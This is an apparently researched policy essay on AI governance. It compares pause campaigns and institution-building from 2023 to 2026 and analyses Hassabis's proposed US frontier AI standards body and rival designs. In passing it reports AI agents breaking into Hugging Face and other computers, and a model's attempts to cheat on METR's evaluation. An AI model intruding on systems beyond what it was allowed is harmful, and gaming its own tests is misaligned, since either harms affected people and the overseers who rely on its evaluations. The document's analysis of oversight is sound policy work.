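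Privileged access is the hardest kind of support for evaluators to replace. If a government taxed developers and gave the money to evaluators, the evaluators would no longer need to please donors or members, but they would still need the developers' permission to see unreleased models and private records. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but it still let them leave its pilot without public notice because it would have had nothing to report without their cooperation.

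## Campaigns for restrictions compared with institution-building, 2023 to 2026

An evaluator cannot enter an AI company without its permission or make the company act on the findings. Campaigners for restrictions want governments to do both, and many also want governments to stop the most advanced work until someone can show that it is safe.

### The pause letter and PauseAI

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. The institute's page lists 31,810 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

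No leading developer paused, and no government forced one to. A year later, in *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) credited the letter with starting a global debate. It made headlines, but much of the debate would probably have happened anyway, because ChatGPT had already been attracting attention for four months when the letter came out. The demand would also have been hard to enforce, because there was no agreed way to measure whether one system was more powerful than another.

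Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying them for these dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He may be right about laboratory research, but governments could have used the time. In March 2023 Britain had no institute for testing AI, METR was still a team inside another organisation, and the European Commission had not yet requested the standards that its AI law would need.

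PauseAI, a volunteer movement that also began in 2023, tries to maintain public pressure between open letters. It demands a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, ultimately under a binding international treaty. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a funding appeal by da Rui and Fournes, reports that the group organised in more than 15 countries and held a conference at the European Parliament on less than $600,000 in three years. The group also brought 300 people to a protest in London, which the appeal describes as the largest AI safety protest up to then. In six months, METR's donors committed more than a hundred times PauseAI's three-year budget. No government has adopted PauseAI's demand, and the group expected its money to run out in October 2026.

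### The California bill

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, was much milder than a pause. It applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down in an emergency, protect whistleblowers and pay for independent audits every year. Both houses of the California legislature passed the bill in August 2024. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic concluded after several amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

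Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models, whatever people used them for, and that it might give the public a false sense of security.

Moderate bills have produced some binding rules on frontier AI, although these rules do not stop anyone from training a more powerful model. SB 1047 passed both chambers of California's legislature before the governor vetoed it, so it came much closer to becoming law than any proposal for a pause has. Some campaigners took the veto as proof that moderation gains nothing, and argued that if companies would fight even a mild bill, the movement might as well demand a pause. But California passed a narrower transparency law the following year. In September 2026 the sponsors of what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI described recent hacking by AI agents as a "warning shot",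 in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

### From a statement on superintelligence to a bill in Congress

In the autumn of 2025 the Future of Life Institute issued its Statement on Superintelligence, which was shorter than its earlier appeal and made a more drastic demand. It called for a ban on developing AI that surpasses people in nearly all intellectual work, to last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories and backing from both American parties. Signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama. The institute's own count later reached about 134,000.

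On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need the department's approval to deploy advanced systems. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind.

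The bill was still in committee in November, according to the Tom's Guide article *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress, but Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown and could veto the bill.

The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that computers have beaten people at certain tasks for decades. Regulators would have to decide how many abilities a system must have before it becomes illegal. They would need tests to do so, and a prosecutor seeking a long prison sentence would have to convince a jury that the tests were sound.

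Campaigners have won binding limits at the local level. In a Senate speech on 2 December, reported in Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*, Sanders said that voters in 46 of 47 communities had chosen to halt or limit data centre construction. But people often oppose a data centre because of its effect on their electricity bills or water supply, and a developer that loses one vote can try to build elsewhere.

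### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published the next letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research deliberately. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, so people who thought a slowdown was premature could still sign.

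The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz quotes a count, based on LinkedIn estimates of staff numbers, in which about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. These are small minorities, though many employees may never have seen the letter, and senior researchers signed in unusually large numbers. Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324 signatories.

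Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours stopping work on superintelligence, thought the letter played down the danger. The signatories wrote that society might need time to "strengthen oversight", and he asked how oversight would solve anything once machines were improving themselves. His objection is serious if oversight is limited to monitoring, but weaker if overseers can stop a training run, and the signatories were asking for the means to do that.

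The letter was a campaign for institutions, and it is too early to say whether it succeeded. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline might help the two governments trust each other, but it does not give either a way to check how fast the other's companies are developing AI.

### Amodei's two essays

In September, Amodei went further than the letter and called for the companies to slow down. His plan started with embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He called for the slowdown because AI had begun to speed up AI research, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents like those in the Hugging Face attack could take over the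 entire internet.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Musk endorsed no specific policy and that Altman did not endorse the whole plan. Governments were less receptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI.

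In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A company in the lead may gain from a rule that slows everyone, because its rivals then find it harder to catch up. That is a good reason for someone else to write the rule, though it doesn't make the rule a bad one.

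On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes laws but still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Under his proposals, frontier developers would have to assess risks before they trained a model or used it internally, and regulators could block dangerous work. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, except for safety work. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would let a qualified agency such as CAISI extend the waiting period and set the thresholds for blocking a model.

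Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period on its own. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*). But Anthropic and OpenAI have continued to release frontier models. Anthropic released two in November, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, from the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

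Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported several criticisms of the second essay. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thought the waiting periods were too short to stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, liked many of the proposals but did not believe Anthropic would fight for them. He said the only federal bill the company had supported contained none of them. Judging Anthropic by the bills it supports is fair, and someone could apply that test by drafting the bill the essay describes, which Anthropic could then publicly support or oppose.

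### Pauses that followed incidents

Developers paused some work in 2026, but campaigners contributed little to those decisions. Altman said the Hugging Face attack forced OpenAI to stop training its models for a time, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". Anthropic's pause in outside cybersecurity testing also followed break-ins by its own models. Each company decided for itself when to resume.

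Anthropic's six-week training delay is more plausibly a campaign success. Amodei says that no incident prompted it, and it followed months of public pressure, including a letter that many of his employees had signed. But he had signed the letter too, so it is hard to tell whether the pressure or his own views led to the delay. He presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop them if a competitor pulled ahead.

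By early December 2026, none of the campaigns had won a binding limit on how powerful a model a company may train, but they may have influenced the companies indirectly. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had been hearing arguments for a slowdown for more than three years when the companies' models began to attack strangers' computers, and those arguments may have made the staff quicker to stop. Nobody can measure this effect, because there is no similar company whose staff had never heard the arguments.

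### The case for campaigning

A voluntary body cannot stop a developer that is determined to continue, because the developer can leave. A government can revoke a company's permission to operate and imprison its executives, so even a small chance of detection might deter them.

Campaigners also argue that governments have not used this power because too few voters have pressed them to. Da Rui and Fournes imagine a policy expert who briefs a member of the European Parliament about catastrophic risk. The politician believes most of it but does nothing, because acting would mean a fight with an industry her government is courting and no voter has asked her to act. In their view, a better briefing would not change this, but six months of letters from her constituents might. The two PauseAI leaders say something similar happened at their Brussels conference, where the Belgian member Saskia Bricmont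 agreed with them but asked for more public support.

One politician's remark, reported by a group that is raising money, is weak evidence. The polls support the argument better. Sanders cited a finding that 81 per cent of Americans think Congress is not doing enough to regulate AI, yet PauseAI's largest protest drew 300 people. Many people are concerned but few have organised, so a lack of organisation may well be the problem. The figures also fit a less encouraging explanation, that most people have mild opinions about AI and vote on other issues.

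PauseAI lists five conditions for an international pause: visible public demand, agreement among experts and leaders, political will in several major powers, a technical and legal framework that is ready to use, and an organisation that can turn a sudden event into political action. Da Rui and Fournes expect such an event to create the opportunity for a pause. They claim to work on the public demand, the political will and the readiness to act, and leave the rest mainly to experts and policy organisations. A campaign group may therefore look like a failure for years and still prove useful in the month after a disaster, which makes it hard for donors to distinguish it beforehand from a group that will never succeed.

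Opponents of a pause worry that it would drive research underground. If governments stopped only commercial laboratories, military programmes might take over frontier development, and outsiders would know even less about them. Campaigners answer that training a frontier model takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide. This is a good answer as long as training needs that much computing power. But an inspector can't tell just from finding a data centre whether the people inside are training a forbidden model or running a permitted one.

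### The case for institution-building

Evaluators can begin work without new laws, as METR did in its pilot with four developers and the UK AISI did in the test that led OpenAI to change GPT-5.5's safeguards. These gains are small compared with a treaty, but people have already benefited from them. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei similarly writes that laws take time, so companies should agree on standards voluntarily while legislators work.

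Campaigners for restrictions also need institutions that can check compliance. If the United States and China agreed to stop training more capable models, each would want to know where the other's large data centres were, what was running in them and whether a new model exceeded the limit. Someone would have to write the definitions, train the inspectors and test the models. If that work began only after the leaders had signed, the agreement might collapse before the inspectors were ready. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and PauseAI's list also includes a framework that is ready to use.

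A legislature that wants to limit what models can do needs much better measurements than current tests provide, and campaigners are not equipped to produce them. For example, METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat. If the law had banned models with a time horizon above 100 hours, the counting method would have determined whether this model was legal.

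Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cite this weakness as a reason not to test models one by one. They argue that nobody can reliably determine what a model might do in future, so regulators would give dangerous companies "a stamp of approval". If they are right, it would be safer to limit the computing power used in training, since inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge abilities. Amodei prefers thresholds based on abilities. A limit on computing power would stop some harmless models and miss a dangerous one trained efficiently enough to stay under the limit. A government could start with limits on computing power and relax them as the tests improved, but it would still need an institution to count the chips.

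Testing also changes little if nobody has to act on the results. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that lawmakers could specify them well enough to stop a reluctant company from gaming them. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept a separate one. Auditors could compare the two, but only a regulator could force the company to follow the stricter one.

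### How the threat of a law affects voluntary rules

A campaign can improve voluntary rules even if it never wins a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled how this might work. People who want a law must spend time and money organising for it. An industry can forestall them by regulating itself enough that the law is no longer worth the effort.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the best available law would benefit the public by 10 units and that the effort of organising for it would offset 4 of them. A campaign would then bring a net gain of 6, so the industry would have to provide slightly more than 6 voluntarily to prevent one. If the effort offset only 2 units, the industry would have to provide slightly more than 8. Campaigners who make organising easier can therefore raise the quality of self-regulation. PauseAI makes organising easier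 directly, for example by giving supporters tools for contacting a politician within a minute.

The three economists tested the idea on toxic releases from factories in American states around 1990. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that releases fell faster in states where more people belonged to such groups. This is a correlation across states, so the threat of new laws might not explain the whole difference. States with many conservationists may also have had stricter inspectors or more demanding customers.

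The reasoning should apply to AI companies, which also want to avoid harsher rules. Amodei published his second essay four weeks after elections that gave Democrats control of the next Congress. That timing fits the model, but it is weak evidence because he had made similar arguments before the elections and Anthropic had just sold shares to the public.

The comparison also fails because AI companies disclose much less than American factories did. The factories had to publish their toxic releases every year, so the public could see roughly how much an industry was doing. Much of what AI companies publish is their own assessment. If the public can't distinguish a voluntary programme worth 8 from one worth 3, a company may as well offer the cheaper one. Responsible Care suggests this danger is real, since its members cut pollution more slowly than the rest of their industry. A campaign is therefore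 more likely to improve self-regulation when independent evaluators can report what the companies are doing.

### How voluntary rules affect support for a law

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019) studied the opposite effect in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* In survey experiments, they varied what voters, activists and government officials read about voluntary environmental programmes. Even modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

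Universal membership, which helped INPO, would make an AI standards body better at policing developers, but also better at persuading people that they don't need a law.

The effect may be weaker for AI than in the experiments. Participants read a short description and answered at once, whereas real voters also hear from campaigners and read about accidents. The heads of several AI companies have said publicly that voluntary rules are not enough, something few polluting companies say. The polling that Sanders cited in December, after a period of voluntary commitments, still showed that a large majority wanted Congress to do more. Officials may be easier to satisfy than voters, because they can cite a voluntary body as evidence of action while avoiding a political fight.

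A calculation with invented figures shows when this loss of support would matter. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that governments will want a pause within a few years, and an independent 20 per cent chance that inspectors will be able to verify one by then. The chance of a working pause is then 10 per cent of 20 per cent, or 2 per cent. Now suppose that donors build an inspectorate. The chance of being able to verify a pause doubles to 40 per cent, but some people conclude that the problem is under control, so the chance that governments want a pause falls to 6 per cent. The chance of a working pause rises slightly, to 2.4 per cent. If the chance that governments want a pause had fallen below 5 per cent, the inspectorate would have made a working pause less likely.

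Without a way to verify a pause, campaigners would achieve nothing by doubling the political will for one. They therefore have a reason to support technical work on verification, as long as its sponsors do not present it as a substitute for a law.

### Whether radicals help moderates

People who work on AI policy often fear that calls for a pause will make everyone concerned about AI safety look unreasonable. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested a version of this fear in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. In two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, people read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement, and some also read about a radical group in the same movement. Those who had read about radicals using tactics such as property destruction supported the moderate group more and saw it as less extreme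 by comparison, even though the moderate group was identical in each case.

The effect came from radical tactics, not from a radical agenda alone. PauseAI has an ambitious demand but uses peaceful methods, and it refuses to ally with groups it expects to encourage violence. The study therefore gives little reason to expect PauseAI's protests to make moderate groups more popular. It also gives no reason to adopt violent tactics, which could injure people and provoke a crackdown that a short online experiment would not capture.

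The experiments also measured support for a moderate group within the same movement. A safety charity that wants compulsory audits could reasonably count as such a group, but a standards body founded by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic probably would not, because many campaigners see those companies as opponents. Favourable answers in an online survey also don't show how Congress would vote. Whether calls for a pause damage moderate proposals, as some fear, or help them, as others hope, remains largely untested for AI.

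### The approaches side by side

| | Campaigns for restrictions | Institution-building |
|---|---|---|
| **What it can deliver** | Binding limits on every developer in a country, or in several countries under a treaty | Tests, audits, shared definitions and the means to verify a limit |
| **Time needed** | Unpredictable; years may pass without a result before an accident creates an opening | Weeks or months for an evaluation, under a year for the EU's code of practice, more than three years for its first harmonised AI standard |
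| **Sources of support** | Volunteers, donors, concerned voters, sympathetic legislators and some company employees | Governments, larger donors, and developers' fees and staff time |
| **Dependence on developers** | Low, although developers can lobby against a bill | High, because evaluators need access to unreleased models and standards bodies often need companies' money and experts |
| **Typical failure** | Many signatures but no law, or a law that nobody can enforce | Sound findings that a developer can ignore, or a reassuring label that weakens support for a law |

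## The proposal for a US frontier AI standards body, June to August 2026

### The order of 2 June

The Trump administration dismissed AI safety rules as a drag on American companies when it took office. It became more interested in testing in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that the company called exceptionally good at exploiting software flaws and did not release to the public. Officials drafted an executive order under which developers could voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before launch. Some companies preferred 14 days, according to *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026).

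Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed the signing that day because he thought the order "could've been a blocker". Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* relays reports that David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had begun to worry the night before that a voluntary review could become mandatory, even though the draft ruled out compulsory licensing. Intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department were also fighting over who would evaluate the models (Görgen, 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*).

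On 2 June Trump signed a revised order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Officials had 60 days to set up a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. The order sets no penalty for refusing and, like the draft, rules out compulsory licensing. Because the order covers only cyber capabilities, it would not apply to a model that was poor at hacking but dangerously good at biology.

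Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating with officials, who had no established procedure for releasing the models. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted, as Axios reports in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Although the official scheme was voluntary, developers therefore faced compulsory requirements in practice and couldn't find out in advance what those requirements were.

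### What Hassabis proposed

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, then the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which called for the United States to set up a standards body to test frontier models. The body would be modelled on FINRA, which brokers fund and the SEC supervises. Hassabis argued that commercial and international competition was pushing AI ahead faster than anyone could understand it. He told Axios that he hoped the body would be running by the end of the year.

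Most of the money would come from the industry. Hassabis gave no figure, but said it had to be enough to attract leading researchers and pay for the computing power needed for large-scale tests. Like INPO, the body would have to match industry pay, which is much higher in AI than in nuclear power.

Under the essay's proposal, the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis went further in his interview with Axios, describing a board with an independent majority that would include winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Industry and government would also have seats. He did not say who would appoint the members, which matters a great deal if the companies are paying.

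The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". It would encourage developers of these models to publish technical details, protect their computer systems, vet key staff and pay for safety research. Models below the thresholds would be exempt, which should spare most start-ups and universities.

Hassabis wanted the body to update these benchmarks regularly, but he didn't say whether the thresholds would rise or fall. If the body raised them as models improved, it would keep the number of reviews manageable, but a model that needed review in January might be exempt by October, though it was just as dangerous. If it left them unchanged, more companies would need a review each year. The body could avoid exempting models that were still dangerous by tying the thresholds to particular dangers, such as the ability to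 help someone make a biological weapon, instead of to the capabilities of the leading models.

Testers would check frontier models for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology, for deception, and for attempts to get around safeguards. For tests that involved national security, the body would work with federal agencies and the US National Labs, the government's research laboratories. Developers would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to do well on them without making it safer.

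At first, developers would share their models voluntarily. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. In a single clause of the essay, Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. But a voluntary body couldn't force a member to slow down, and competitors that agree to hold back products may face antitrust claims.

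### One imagined model under review

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to release a model on 1 October. In August the model scores above the body's thresholds, so it counts as frontier-class. The developer gives the body access on 1 September. The body's staff try to make the model break into computers, while scientists at a national laboratory test what it can do with biology. On 21 September the scientists find that it gives useful help with a dangerous pathogen if a user splits the request into innocent-looking parts.

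In the voluntary stage, the body can only report this to the developer. The developer may repair the safeguards, postpone the launch or go ahead on 1 October anyway. In the mandatory stage, the developer can't offer the model in the United States until it passes. If someone finds another serious weakness after release, the developer is supposed to work with the body to fix it.

Even a cooperative developer would have only ten days to repair the safeguards and have them tested again. UK AISI ran into this difficulty with GPT-5.5. The timetable could also be much shorter, because the essay makes 30 days before release the maximum, whereas Kahn reported it as the minimum. A developer could submit its model on 26 September and still comply with the plan. A mandatory version would need a minimum period and a rule for restarting it after a major change.

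A developer might also avoid the review by running the benchmarks with poor tools, so that its model scores below the thresholds. Hassabis expects companies to want to reach the thresholds, because being a "Frontier Lab" would carry prestige. He may be right about a start-up that wants to impress customers, but prestige would matter little to a company that expects its model to fail the review.

The review would also come too late to cover internal use, which METR examined in its pilot. The developer's staff might have been using the hypothetical model since June to write software or help train its successor.

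### Who could stop a release

Three other designs gave the government a larger role. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for binding rules modelled on the FAA's. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), dated the same day as Trump's order, proposed building on CAISI. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a design in which only the government could impose binding consequences.

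| | Which models | Who tests them | If a model looks too dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hassabis** | Models above benchmark scores that the body sets | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | The developer decides at first; later the model can't enter the US market |
| **Amodei** | Models above a threshold of computing power | A government agency, or private evaluators that the government authorises | The government can block or reverse the release |
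| **OpenAI** | The most capable models | CAISI | CAISI recommends changes and the developer decides |
| **ARI** | Models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, by developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by private ones | The government can order a halt, and a court reviews the order |

Amodei said he had not wanted such rules in 2023 and 2024, because legislators might have targeted the wrong risks. Anthropic had supported disclosure laws instead. He thought Mythos had settled the question by showing that AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. His proposal limits the government's power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. It also calls for protection against political favouritism. Within days of the essay,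 the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's own models. Officials could evidently already obstruct a release, and Amodei's proposal would at least have required them to give reasons that a developer could check.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI wanted Congress to make CAISI permanent and give it enough money and staff to evaluate every leading model before public release. CAISI could not block a model, but the developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Fatima Khan (2026), in a critique of the same title, objects that this rule would bind developers least when CAISI was busiest. For example, if CAISI could evaluate two models a month and five developers each submitted one in September, three models could be released without a finished evaluation.

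OpenAI's rule protects developers from an agency that delays them through incompetence or malice. But Khan's alternative, a short extension with a fixed end, would give them much of the same protection without letting an untested model through as soon as a deadline passed. She also warns about OpenAI's proposal to have federal law override state laws on the same risks. If Congress did this before CAISI's tests were ready, California's rules would disappear years before anything replaced them.

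Khan points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so the government could assess them itself instead of waiting for a market of private auditors to develop. ARI's plan starts with government examiners, who would check whether each developer followed its own safety framework and whether the framework met federal minimum standards, which could become stricter but never laxer. If enough good private examiners appeared, each developer would choose one to work alongside the government. In the last phase, the government would assign each developer a second private examiner to take over most of the government's work. Each developer would then face an examiner it had not picked, which deals with the danger of developers shopping around for a lenient one, as manufacturers might among testing laboratories.

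ARI's plan would also let senior officials halt a model's development, internal use or release in an emergency. The order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. These limits are the best safeguard in any of the four designs against officials misusing a power to block. Unlike Hassabis's plan, ARI's also covers internal use. But it would require the most from the government, which would have to recruit and keep many examiners at a time when CAISI was struggling to keep a director.

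### Support from rivals and from Washington

Hassabis had spent months briefing the administration, other developers and European officials before he published his essay. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, endorsed the idea. Altman and Musk called it thoughtful, though neither committed his company to anything. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent", according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*.

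More surprisingly, Sacks also saw merit in the proposal. He had helped to block the May order because a voluntary review might become mandatory, and Hassabis openly proposed to make his review mandatory. But Kahn reported that Sacks preferred a self-regulatory body to direct government regulation.

The plan suited the administration because Trump had promised not to license AI, and a private body that began with voluntary tests would not look like a licensing office. It also spared taxpayers the expense, since developers would pay for it. A former federal official said in CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* that the administration had attacked "guardrails" for so long that it had no other word for the security tests it now wanted, and the plan offered a way around that problem. Developers had just seen Anthropic's best models go offline overnight, which gave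 them good reason to prefer a published procedure.

However, the voluntary start that made the plan attractive also postponed the hardest political step, making the rules binding. Hassabis wrote that formal rules "could quickly follow" successful tests. The president can invite companies to submit models, but a private body would probably need an act of Congress before it could keep a model off the American market. Congress took 45 years to make membership in FINRA's predecessor compulsory.

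### Objections to the plan

Many critics objected to the conflict of interest. Carmi Levy, an independent technology analyst, called the proposal a "self-serving roadmap", and Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner said that self-regulation was not viable, according to Kahn. Hassabis would point to the board's independent majority and the federal supervisor above it.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, doubt that this is enough. FINRA's public governors already outnumber its industry representatives, but people still worry that the public governors' interests will shift over time. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare the plan with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. The comparison is a little unfair to Hassabis, because a bond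 issuer could choose among several agencies, whereas a developer would have only one standards body. But while membership was voluntary, a large developer could threaten to stop paying. A compulsory fee that did not depend on test results would remove that threat.

Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting voluntarily but wanted independent audits and "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory rules. Trying out a test before making anyone pass it is reasonable, since a bad test could keep safe models off the market or let dangerous ones through. But Hassabis did not say who would decide that the tests were good enough, or by when. If a board that included the developers made the decision, they could keep finding faults in the tests and stay in the voluntary stage indefinitely. A law could give developers a reason to help improve the tests by setting a date on which the rules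 became binding unless the supervising agency reported that the tests did not work.

Kahn points out that rules for the American market also would not cover a model that a government built for its own military or intelligence services. Hassabis could fairly reply that no domestic regulator can solve this, and that shared tests would help if governments ever wanted to negotiate limits. Altman had proposed an international forum that would certify countries as well as companies and use access to frontier models and markets as leverage. That leverage might influence a country that wanted American technology, but probably not one with strong developers of its own.

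Foreign companies are a more immediate problem. Under Hassabis's plan, any frontier model, foreign or American, would have to pass before deployment in the United States. Kahn thinks this could create a global standard, much as drug regulators in many countries rely on American approvals. The requirement would work best for a company that sells access to a model on its own servers, because the authorities could cut off its American customers.

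It would work much less well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. American authorities could tell cloud companies not to host a model that had failed testing, but they couldn't remove copies from private computers or from other countries. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months dangerous capabilities could exist in open-source models beyond any government's control. The board seats he proposes for open-source representatives would give these developers a voice but wouldn't solve the problem. Testing before release matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model afterwards. But the body would have the least power over foreign developers who publish such models.

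### How to design the body

Nguyen had been the NSA's chief AI officer, and Tabassi had been NIST's chief AI adviser. With Duffy, they argued that the choice of FINRA as a model mattered less than decisions about money, access and secrecy that Hassabis had left open.

Nguyen and colleagues mainly recommended splitting the work among separate organisations. One would define "safe" and "tested" without taking money from AI companies. The companies would pay for shared testing tools, which give them less opportunity to influence the outcome. Public-interest organisations would then evaluate the models. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that RAND, which has experience of classified research, could work with the Center for Democracy & Technology, which specialises in civil rights.

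This is better protection than an independent board alone, because a developer could stop paying for the tools without putting pressure on the people who write the definitions. They did not name a source for the non-industry money, but it may be possible to raise, since donors already support METR and writing specifications costs much less than running large tests.

They also wanted each developer to promise money and access together for several years, including access to models it used only internally. This would prevent a company from quietly withdrawing one while publicizing the other, a protection that METR's pilot lacked.

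Keeping secrets would be harder for an AI body than it is for FINRA. A test that shows how a model can attack a power grid is valuable to an enemy, and a body with early access to every leading model would attract spies. Nguyen and colleagues proposed public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details for officials with clearance. A small group of intelligence staff would tell the testers about current threats but would not write the tests. If the founders did not set these boundaries before the first alarming result, officials might classify so much that the public could no longer judge the body's work.

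The advice to certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, instead of a particular model on a particular day, is less convincing on its own. A model may change soon after a test, but a developer could also follow an approved process and still release something dangerous, as it could under ISO/IEC 42001. The body would have to check the process, test the model, and report how uncertain the results were.

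Finally, they wanted seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and protected funding to study effects on matters such as privacy. Allies would be more likely to accept the results if they had helped shape them. But a broader board with more subjects to study would take longer to set up, and Hassabis wanted to start within months.

### The draft order that stalled

The White House was already considering a similar body when Hassabis published his essay. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal, which Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing. The SEC would oversee the new body. PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026) connects the proposal with complaints about the government's recent curbs on new models.

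Officials then drafted an executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for developers of the most advanced models and circulated it within the administration, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The draft had reportedly stalled by 28 August (Hess, 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach*).

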